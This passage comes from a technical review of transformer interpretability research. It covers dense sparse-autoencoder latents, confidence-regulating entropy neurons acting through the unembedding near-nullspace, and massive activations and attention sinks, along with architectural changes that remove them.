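The continuation sometimes follows one of the topics even without steering, so the score counts only cases in which steering changed the verdict, called flips. If steering only added randomness, about half of the flips would go the intended way. The share was much higher for the best pairs, reaching 81.5% for a pair at layer 13 that, in one text, distinguished children's mental health from mentions of a podcast. The comparison included only pairs with at least 40 flips. If flips were independent, 30 correct flips out of 40 would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. However, the score ignores texts in which steering changed nothing, so 81.5% is not the share of texts that steering controls.

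The judge then repeated the task with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the casino pair, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 4% to 71%. Across the 11 highest-scoring pairs, it averaged about 4% with phrases from the same text and 69% with those from other texts.

This is good evidence that the latents don't encode fixed, concrete topics. If a latent encoded the Golden Gate Bridge, steering with it should produce writing that resembles the latent's examples from any text. But the experiment doesn't rule out a more abstract fixed meaning. If 7541 always meant "details of the main subject" and 2009 always meant "events around it", steering towards 7541 would produce facts about casinos in one text and about healthcare in another. A judge who compared the healthcare passage with phrases about casinos would probably answer "unclear", even though the latent meant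 the same thing in both texts.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also note that explanations of any latent may become too specific when all the examples come from one text. A useful control would be to give the judge the same task for latents with a known abstract meaning, such as position in the sentence, and see whether "unclear" verdicts rise as much.

A more direct test would use many texts with the same structure but different topics. If latent 7541 always fired on the main subject, the abstract reading would be more likely. If it fired on the main subject in some texts and on a different topic in others, the register hypothesis would be more likely, especially if researchers also found the attention heads that read the sign and retrieve the matching topic. Language models have mechanisms for marking which items in a text belong together, such as binding vectors,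 but nobody has shown that these latents are part of one.

Later work shows that how a fixed direction relates to content can change in larger models too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to general questions. They then replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness. Answers to general questions mostly stayed on the correct side, but answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" switched sides. Steering along one direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

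This result too could mean that the direction changes its meaning, or that it always represents something like "true for the character the model is playing". Lampinen and colleagues think their results are consistent with the model adopting a role, which fits the second reading well.

Uneven steering effects aren't specific to dense latents either. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) looked for the direction that most promotes a given concept in each context. These directions kept only 10–40% of their alignment with the best direction when moved to another context. So even a latent with a stable meaning may steer well in one text and poorly in another.

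New kinds of dictionary could help researchers study signals that last for a whole passage. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each latent learns its own timescale, so some change slowly and others quickly. But the slow latents are smooth partly because they are designed to accumulate activity over many tokens. The long runs in Gemma 2 2B are stronger evidence of lasting signals, since nothing in the SAE's design encourages them.

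### From structure to topic to output

The classes appear at different depths. Sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10, and most word-class latents are also in the early layers. Context-binding latents are in the middle layers, and alphabet latents become dense only at the end. The main exception is latents for position in the whole text, which occur throughout the model. Overall, the dense latents shift from encoding the structure of the text to encoding its topics and then the choice of the next token.

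The number of dense latents, by contrast, is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. It also spikes briefly in the first five layers, mostly because some word-class latents fire just often enough to count as dense. The spikes disappear when the threshold for dense is 20% instead of 10%, and Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in SAE training.

They also used principal angles to compare the subspaces that dense latents span at different layers. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. A median angle near 0° means the subspaces largely overlap, and one near 90° means they have little in common.

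Dense latents, here those that fired on more than 20% of tokens, shared one subspace in layers 0 to 4 and another in layers 10 to 22. The last few layers differed from both. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a signal written around layer 10 can persist for many layers, which would suit information about the current topic. However, a direction in a shared subspace may not mean the same thing at every layer.

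As a control, Sun and colleagues picked 100 non-dense latents at random from each layer and found almost no overlap between layers. But random samples from a dictionary of 16,000 latents will mostly contain different features at each layer, so we should expect little overlap even if sparse features are also stable. The control shows that overlap isn't automatic, but it doesn't show that dense directions are more stable than sparse ones.

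### The unexplained majority

The six classes together include less than half of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. Some of the rest may have simple descriptions that the tests don't cover. For example, the earlier workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* described latents that fire on topic sentences and on numbers, but the taxonomy has no separate class for either. The taxonomy also comes from one small model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity level at each layer.

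Other dense latents may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, as Sun and colleagues suspect, and so have no single meaning. Such a mixture can be dense even if every feature in it is rare. For example, a latent that responded to 50 independent features, each present on 1% of tokens, would fire on $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of all tokens.

Such a mixture could pass one of the tests. If most of the 50 features were specific nouns and verbs, "meaningful word" would predict the latent's firing fairly well, and it would count as a word-class latent. Seeing the latent split in a wider dictionary wouldn't be enough to show that it was a mixture. A wider dictionary has room to separate the 50 features, but Dorrell's analysis predicts that latents for truly dense variables will also split if the dictionary is wide enough.

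## How models adjust confidence through directions the output barely reads

The sixth class of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B is hard to interpret from the text that activates it alone. Sun and colleagues call these nullspace latents because they line up with directions in the residual stream that hardly change any logit. They account for 40% of all dense latents at layer 25, the last layer. A signal in such a direction can still change how confident the model is in its next token.

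### Directions that hardly change any logit

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. A singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of $d$ simple pieces:

$$W_U = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d \ge 0$$

The $v_i$ are orthogonal directions in the residual stream, and each $u_i$ is a pattern of changes across the vocabulary. Moving the final vector one unit along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i u_i$. Since $u_i$ has length 1, the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. A direction with $\sigma_i = 0$ lies in the nullspace and changes no logits, and directions with very small singular values form a near-nullspace.

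*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear near-nullspace in GPT-2 Small. The singular values of the map from the model's 768-dimensional residual stream to its 50,257 tokens drop almost to zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no effect on the output. This is odd, because a map to that many tokens could use all 768 dimensions. Dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, may be part of the cause. Of two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values, especially among the last ten or so.

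A few months earlier, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) had studied a wider set of such directions in Llama 2, the 5% with the smallest singular values. Cancedda called signals in this subspace "dark", by analogy with dark matter, and concluded that they mainly support attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention whatever their meaning. The initial hypothesis was that models used these signals to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing them from the residual stream hurt prediction more than removing random directions did, up to about layer 20 of 40.

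### How the length of a vector sets confidence

Near-null directions can affect the output because the model rescales its final vector before the unembedding. RMSNorm, the rescaling step in many current models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its length. Suppose the part of the vector that the unembedding reads has length $r$, and a component of the model adds a part of length $n$ in the nullspace:

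1. The added part is at right angles to the readable part, so the total length rises from $r$ to $\sqrt{r^2 + n^2}$.
2. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by this greater length, so the readable part shrinks by a factor of $r / \sqrt{r^2 + n^2}$.
3. Every logit shrinks by the same factor, and so does every gap between two logits.
4. The probabilities become more even, and their entropy rises.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$, measured in nats, and is zero when the model is certain. The table shows a case with two candidate tokens, a readable part of length 10 and an initial logit gap of 2.

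| Length of null part | Shrinking factor | Logit gap | Probability of top token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 88% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.99 | 88% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 86% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 80% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 71% | 0.60 |

Increasing the null part makes the model less confident, but the top token remains the most likely however large the null part becomes. The effect is the same as raising the sampling temperature, here from 1 to 1.41 when the null part has length 10. The table shows that a small null part has almost no effect, because the two lengths combine through their squares, so a component that works this way has to write a large vector.

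### Entropy neurons

Before they knew about this mechanism, researchers noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that had unusually large output weights but moved all logits by nearly the same amount, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Training penalises large weights, so neurons that keep them are probably useful. Increasing the activation of these neurons changed the entropy of the output more than increasing the activation of other neurons did, so they became known as entropy neurons.

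Stolfo and colleagues showed that the neurons act through the rescaling step. They fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the total effect. They then repeated the measurement while holding the divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two hardly differed. For six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues also measured how much of a neuron's output vector $w$ lies in the near-nullspace, with $V_0$ holding the last few singular directions as columns:

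$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^{\top} w\|}{\|w\|}$$

Neurons with a high $\rho$ were the ones that acted mostly through the rescaling.

Repeated text gives the clearest example of what such a neuron does. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 tokens followed by a copy of the same 100. During the second copy, the model can predict almost every token from the first, and its entropy falls. One entropy neuron partly counteracts this. When the researchers stopped its activation from rising above its average in the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, making correct predictions slightly worse but avoiding a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

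In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 models until each rescaling step divided by a fixed number, whatever the vector's length. The models still predicted text nearly as well as before. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the altered model. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86. The disabled neurons probably explain only part of this drop, since Baroni and colleagues think it is too large to have a single cause.

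The mechanism matters more in some models than in others. Stolfo and colleagues estimate that rescaling accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Large weights also don't reliably identify these neurons. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found neurons in Llama 3 8B that write into the near-nullspace but have smaller output weights than most others.

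Later work confirms that entropy neurons affect confidence, but doesn't show that they fully explain it. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), ablating the top 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy on a question-answering task, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer did almost nothing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, and concludes that these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it covers only the neurons' weights, and the same neurons could be active to different degrees in the two versions.

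Models can also adjust their confidence more directly. Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which shift each logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move towards overall token frequencies, and these neurons can strengthen or counteract that shift. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) finds ordinary SAE latents with a similar influence. In a Llama model, suppressing 63 latents that tracked uncertainty but not correctness lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. Accuracy changed little partly because these were the 63 of 160 candidates that had individually passed a test for preserving it.

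### Nullspace latents in a sparse dictionary

If a model writes large vectors into the near-nullspace of its unembedding matrix, an SAE has to reconstruct them, because its training objective weights squared error equally in every direction. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for latents that reconstruct these vectors. For each latent in the layer 25 dictionary, they measured how much of its encoder direction lay in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding matrix, much as Stolfo and colleagues had done for neurons. They called a latent aligned if this share was above 0.2.

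Only 0.4% of the latents passed, or about 65 out of 16,000, but 75% of those were dense. The cutoff is lenient, since a latent that just passes has only 4% of its squared length in the ten directions ($0.2^2 = 0.04$), so most of what it responds to may lie elsewhere. The number of dense latents also suggests this. Even if the nearly 50 dense latents all came in antipodal pairs, they would form more than 20 lines, and ten dimensions can hold only ten lines at right angles to each other.

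Sun and colleagues tested what the aligned latents do by removing the signal along a latent's direction and measuring the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. They compared the latents with a share above 0.3, one from each antipodal pair, with 50 random latents. Removing some of the aligned latents' directions changed entropy much more than removing the random ones did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. The combined activation of this latent and its antipodal partner, 13748, correlated strongly with the model's entropy.

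Removing the pair's signal lowered entropy, as the mechanism predicts, because a shorter vector leads to larger logits. The effect shrank substantially but did not vanish when the researchers froze the RMSNorm divisor at its original value, so the direction probably also has some direct influence on the logits.

Other aligned latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and their function is unknown. Sun and colleagues speculate that some carry the signal for attention sinks, but the ablations don't test this. The term "nullspace latent" therefore describes a latent's direction and only in some cases its function.

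### The near-nullspace also carries content

The near-nullspace can affect the choice of token as well as store length, at least in the wider band of directions that Cancedda studied. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu replaced the part of the final vector in the bottom 5% of directions with its average, and compared this with random changes of the same length. Xu held the RMSNorm divisor fixed, so the replacement could not act by changing the vector's length. In every model, the replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times more on average.

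The explanation is that a singular value counts every token equally and a prediction does not. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in the logit of token $t$ and $N$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Xu writes the squared distance that the logits move, $D$, and the approximate change in the prediction, $F$, as sums over pairs of tokens:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<t'} (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\, p_{t'}\, (\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2$$

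$D$ measures logit changes from their average, since adding the same amount to every logit has no effect. In an example based on Xu's, a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. If the logit for "cup" rises by 0.1 and the logit for "glass" falls by 0.1, $D$ is 0.02 and $F$ is 0.005. If the logits for two very unlikely tokens change by these amounts instead, $D$ is still 0.02 but $F$ is almost zero. The smallest singular directions contain a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates, so a small movement along these directions can determine which one ranks higher.

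However, the effect varied a lot between texts. The prediction changed more than it did under random changes in only 47–68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. The band is also much wider than the subspaces in the work on entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B it contains about 205 directions, while Sun and colleagues used ten. The last few directions may have almost no direct effect on the output even if the rest of the band carries fine distinctions between words.

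Entropy neurons themselves may have this direct influence. Tighidet and colleagues gave models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and checked whether the model copied the statement or answered from memory. Among Phi-1.5's answers that were originally neither copied nor from memory, ablating 12 entropy neurons turned 2.5% into copies, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Llama 3 8B, ablating entropy neurons turned 6.2% of such answers into copies. Answers from memory rarely changed, with only 0.4% becoming copies in Phi-1.5.

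These effects are small, but rescaling the logits can't by itself produce them in Llama 3 8B. The neurons are in the last layer, so they affect only the logits for the next token, and the model always chose the most likely token. Dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest. The changed answers must therefore come from what the neurons write directly to the logits.

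Dark signals in earlier layers affect the use of context much more. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, gave Qwen3 8B passages containing a fact that contradicts common knowledge. The model preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. They then shuffled the dark part of the residual stream between tokens in layers 20 to 23, restoring each vector's original length afterwards and leaving the first token unchanged. The preference fell to 22%. Shuffling a different subspace, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, only lowered it to 81%. The dark shuffle barely changed accuracy on factual questions without a passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference fell less, from 83% to 65%.

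This revives Cancedda's original guess that dark directions carry information over long distances. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that the signals influence which tokens attention heads attend to, but they haven't identified the circuit.

### Confidence signals and circuit graphs

The confidence signal in Gemma 2 2B is dense in that its latents fire often, but it is low-dimensional and mostly understood. A single antipodal pair of latents carries much of it, and one formula describes how it changes the output.

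Standard circuit graphs would still omit this mechanism, because they freeze the rescaling factors. A latent that writes only into the nullspace then has almost no direct connection to any logit, even if it halves all of them. Baroni and colleagues measured the error that freezing causes in GPT-2 Small. With the final rescaling frozen, estimates of attention heads' direct effects on the correct token's logit were off by an average of 49% of the average effect.

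A larger dictionary wouldn't solve this problem, but treating the length of the vector as a quantity to explain might. If $x$ is the final vector and a latent adds $z D$ to it, the latent's share of the squared length is

$$\frac{z\,\langle D, x\rangle}{\|x\|^2}$$

These shares add up to 1 across all parts of $x$, including the residue. In the example with two parts of length 10, the null part has a share of one half. A graph could show each latent's share next to its direct effect on the logits. The shares would have to be recalculated at every layer, since each layer rescales the vector before reading it.

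## Massive activations, attention sinks and register tokens

A confidence latent works by lengthening the last vector in the residual stream. In the middle layers of most language models, a few tokens have vectors that are ten to several thousand times longer than the others. The extra length comes from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream. These tokens are usually also attention sinks, which means they receive much of the attention. A register token is a blank token that designers add to a model's input to take over this role.

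Massive activations and attention sinks appear in practically every text, and nearly every token attends to the sink, so they may be structure that no sparse dictionary can avoid. This can be tested by retraining a model with a different design. If it predicts text equally well without them, they are caused by the architecture rather than by the structure of language.

Researchers found these structures in separate lines of work. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues showed that a language model can keep writing beyond the length of its training texts if it always keeps the sink tokens in memory. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, credit that work with showing that sinks matter in practice. Also in 2023, Darcet and colleagues found a counterpart in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Some background patches had unusually long vectors.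 Delisle and Tan (2026) explain in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the models were reusing these patches for internal computation. Darcet and colleagues added register tokens so that the models could store intermediate results there instead.

In 2024, Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu described massive activations in language models, which they defined as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median size in their layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports the same pattern at lower values in small models.

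### Why attention collects on one token

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere. Suppose it looks back over 100 tokens and gives the first one a score 7 points higher than the rest. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, then gives the first token a share of

$$\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7} + 99} \approx 0.92$$

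The head's output is a weighted sum of one value vector from each token. Sink tokens have unusually short value vectors, so the output is only about 8% of the average of the other 99. If one of those 99 tokens matches the head's query and scores 10 points above the other 98, it takes 95% of the attention, and the output is almost that token's full value vector. The sink therefore lets the strength of the head's output vary with the input.

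Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer one of several explanations for why models benefit from attention sinks. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, they argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing the representations of different tokens too thoroughly. They also found that models trained without a special start token still form a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first. But if every training text began with a start token, removing that token later removed the sink.

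### How a spike forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations, which they call spikes, through Llama and Qwen models. The process starts in the early attention layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so these layers apply the same linear map to it in every text and turn its vector towards a particular direction $s$. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike in first position, but the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can produce spikes in a similar way, because early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

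An early MLP then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. If $h$ is the normalised vector that the MLP reads, its output in an affected coordinate $k$ is roughly

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

with a very large $\lambda_k$. The squaring matters because a token that is twice as well aligned with $s$ gets four times the output. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers.

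The spike persists in the residual stream because layers only add to the stream, and later additions to these coordinates are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike. Layers near the end of the model then cancel the spike by adding almost the same values with the opposite sign. The 31st layer does this in Llama 2 7B, and the last two of 36 layers do it in Qwen3 8B.

In between, every attention layer normalises the vector before using it, which shrinks the coordinates that distinguish the token to near zero. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two equal to 1,000 and the rest around 1 in size. Its root mean square is about 22, so after normalisation the two large coordinates are about 45 and the others about 0.05. A second token with the same two large coordinates and different values elsewhere would have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the first. Attention heads therefore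 receive nearly the same vector from every spike token in every text.

A head compares its query with a key computed from each earlier token. Because the normalised spike vector is nearly constant, its key is also nearly constant and lies in a space of only one or two dimensions. A head has a sink if its queries usually lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe spikes as implicit parameters of the model, because they supply a constant that the weights could have stored directly.

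### Disagreements about the amplifier

The squared formula assumes that SiLU, the nonlinear function in these MLPs, leaves the relevant values nearly unchanged, which reduces the MLP to a product of two linear maps. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this holds in Llama 2 7B. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that only one of the six models they checked approximately meets this condition.

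They traced the spike to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B this is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 for the first token of one text, while no other coordinate exceeded 2 in size. When they gave the MLP random vectors with the largest value moved to coordinate 894, its output showed massive activations. Moving the largest value to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not produce them.

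Mao and colleagues also proved that when one input coordinate $x$ is very large, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector, even without the assumption about SiLU. In both accounts, then, the MLP squares its trigger, but they describe the trigger and the approximation differently. In Llama 3.2 1B, one neuron supplies nearly all of the fixed vector, accounting for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients. The signal that dominates the residual stream thus starts with one input coordinate and one neuron, so the computation behind it is extremely sparse.

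Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, put more emphasis on the normalisation before the MLP. In Qwen3 4B, the normalisation's learned scaling weights at layer 7 amplify the first token far more than other tokens, and the MLP then amplifies it much further. They report one such layer in each model they studied. This may not hold for all models, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two steps that write massive activations in Qwen2.5 7B, and others have found that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build theirs in stages.

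### Whether spikes cause sinks

Removing the massive activation from a trained model also removes its attention sinks. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first MLP's contribution to the start token in Llama 3 8B. The start token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, and the share of heads with a sink on that token fell from at least 85% to zero.

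Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a different conclusion by training models from scratch. Their baseline was a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and each variant differed from it in one respect. The table shows some of the variants. The sink ratio measures how many heads put a large share of their attention on a sink. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower perplexity is better.

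| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

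Normalising each block's output cut the largest activation by 86% but left attention sinks almost unchanged. DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately regardless of the vector's length, removed the massive activations and produced more sinks than before. The heads still attended to the first token but distinguished it in some other way, so sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because of the pre-norm design of modern transformers, which normalises each block's input but doesn't limit the size of what the block adds to the residual stream.

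The two results are compatible. The heads of Llama 3 8B learned to use the spike to locate the sink, so they lose the sink when the spike disappears. A model trained without spikes learns a different marker. Chen and colleagues also point out that deleting an MLP's output from a trained model changes a vector's direction as well as its length, so one can't tell which change mattered.

In the last row of the table, the training loss covered only predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context. Most sinks disappeared, and perplexity did not get worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text, by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens. The narrow heads in the fourth row probably have few sinks because eight dimensions leave little room to separate the sink's key from the rest. That model also predicts text worse than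 any other in the table, so its lack of sinks doesn't count as a successful removal.

### Why the values grow so large

Normalisation discards a vector's length before any layer reads it, so it is odd that training should push some values into the thousands. Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each activation should change to reduce the loss. For a head with attention weights $a_{ts}$ from token $t$ to token $s$, the gradient that reaches the value vector of token $s$ is

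$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. If 2,000 later tokens each put half their attention on the first token, it receives half the sum of 2,000 gradients. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

During backpropagation, RMSNorm divides the gradient by roughly the root mean square of its input vector. So when a token's vector is very large, much less of the gradient that accumulates at that token passes further back. On this account, massive activations develop during training because they reduce these gradients and keep training stable.

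To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the gradient another way to shrink, using a method called V-scale. It multiplies each value vector by $r/(r + C)$, where $r$ is the vector's squared length and $C$ is a learned constant. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so this mostly affects them. In a model with 300 million parameters, the median gradient at the first token fell from 40 times the average of its neighbours to less than 6 times. The massive activations shrank a great deal, but the sinks remained. Because V-scale also shrinks the value vectors, the researchers trained a control that changed only the gradients, and got the same pattern. The largest model they tried, with a billion parameters, had comparable overall performance on standard tasks with and without V-scale.

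The control makes this the best evidence so far on why the values grow. McClendon and colleagues refined the account by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient at the sink followed the vector's total length, and the largest coordinate had no special role. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, limits the growth. In their experiments, the peak size scaled roughly as one over the square root of the decay strength, so quartering the decay strength would roughly double the peak. This fits the retrained 7B model, whose largest activation more than tripled without weight decay.

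The model trained only on long contexts had less than a third as many sinks as the baseline, but its largest activation was ten times higher. This is harder to explain, because weaker sinks should collect less gradient and need less damping. The few remaining sink heads may have collected an unusually large share of the gradient, but nobody seems to have measured the gradients in that model.

The affected coordinates also differ between training runs. Three versions of Pythia 410M, trained from different random seeds, have no top-three sink coordinates in common. Within each run, the same coordinates carry the spike from early in training onward, but which ones they are is due to chance.

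### Spikes and compressed representations

In the middle layers, the activations for a text often seem to collapse into very few dimensions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a large enough spike must produce this effect. Stack the vectors for a text's tokens into a matrix. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the others lie along the first one's direction. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix then satisfies

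$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

One direction therefore accounts for at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$ of the matrix's total squared size. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99.9%, even if $\alpha$ is zero. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the actual share was almost equal to the bound.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models first mix information between tokens, then compress it, then refine it for the output. The proof supports the compression stage less than it may seem to, because the other 999 tokens could spread evenly over every available dimension and the matrix would look just as compressed. Showing that the model condenses its representation of the text would require measuring compression without the spike tokens. The sinks give more direct evidence about mixing, since a head that attends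 almost entirely to the first token does little of it.

*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in Evo, a model trained on DNA rather than text. At the 11th layer, activations grow sharply and their dimensionality drops sharply.

### Taking sinks out of the architecture

If a sink supplies a constant that lets heads turn themselves down, then a model with another way to do this shouldn't need one. Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu tried the simplest version in 2024 by giving attention layers explicit biases that training could adjust. Massive activations then did not form. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, goes further and builds a sink into the softmax:

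$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{z_{tj}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{i \le t} e^{z_{ti}}}$$

Here $z_{tj}$ is the usual score for token $j$, and $b$ is a learned number that belongs to no token, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found neither attention sinks nor massive activations on the real tokens in GPT-OSS. This shows that a capable model can work without them, but to see whether the change makes the model worse, one would need to compare it with an otherwise identical model that uses ordinary attention.

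Gated attention allows that comparison by multiplying each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that in the first large test, this cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training more stable. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models now use gated attention. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added such gates to their 7B model, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, while perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0. Trainable gates that ignored the input left the sink ratio at 42.2%. So the sink must be providing control that depends on the context, which a fixed setting for each head can't supply.

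Kim and colleagues tested whether the gates shrink everything equally by comparing directions aligned with the attention sinks to other directions in a one-billion-parameter gated Qwen model. After they corrected for overall scale, the sink-aligned directions kept 74% of their strength and the others kept 94.5%. When they replaced each token's gates with their average, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%, so most of the selectivity came from treating channels differently. This may be specific to how this model uses its gates, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a single gate per head suppressed sinks almost as well.

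Other interventions keep ordinary attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to make its attention sparse. Attention to the start token fell to almost zero from layer 5 onwards, whereas in the original model it stayed high throughout the later layers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) instead gives the sink a token of its own. A model can't predict much from a start token except which words commonly begin a text, so the method drops that prediction from the training loss. The start token can then serve purely as a register.

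#### What remains after the sinks are gone

Qiu and colleagues found that another kind of outlier remains. In GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and other models, a few fixed coordinates are unusually large on almost every token. They call these coordinates residual sinks and think the sinks rescale the rest of the vector, much as the confidence latents do at the last layer. The normalisation step's learned weights then shrink the large coordinates themselves. In one model, nearly all of these weights were close to 1, but the weight for the large coordinate was as low as 0.004.

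A residual sink is denser than an attention sink because it is present on nearly every token. It also seems to be replaceable. Qiu and colleagues added a small gate after each normalisation step in a 2-billion-parameter model that already had gated attention. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. In a 24-billion-parameter model, the average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 52.7 to 54.8. But when the researchers capped activations at 100 in a model without gates, training failed.

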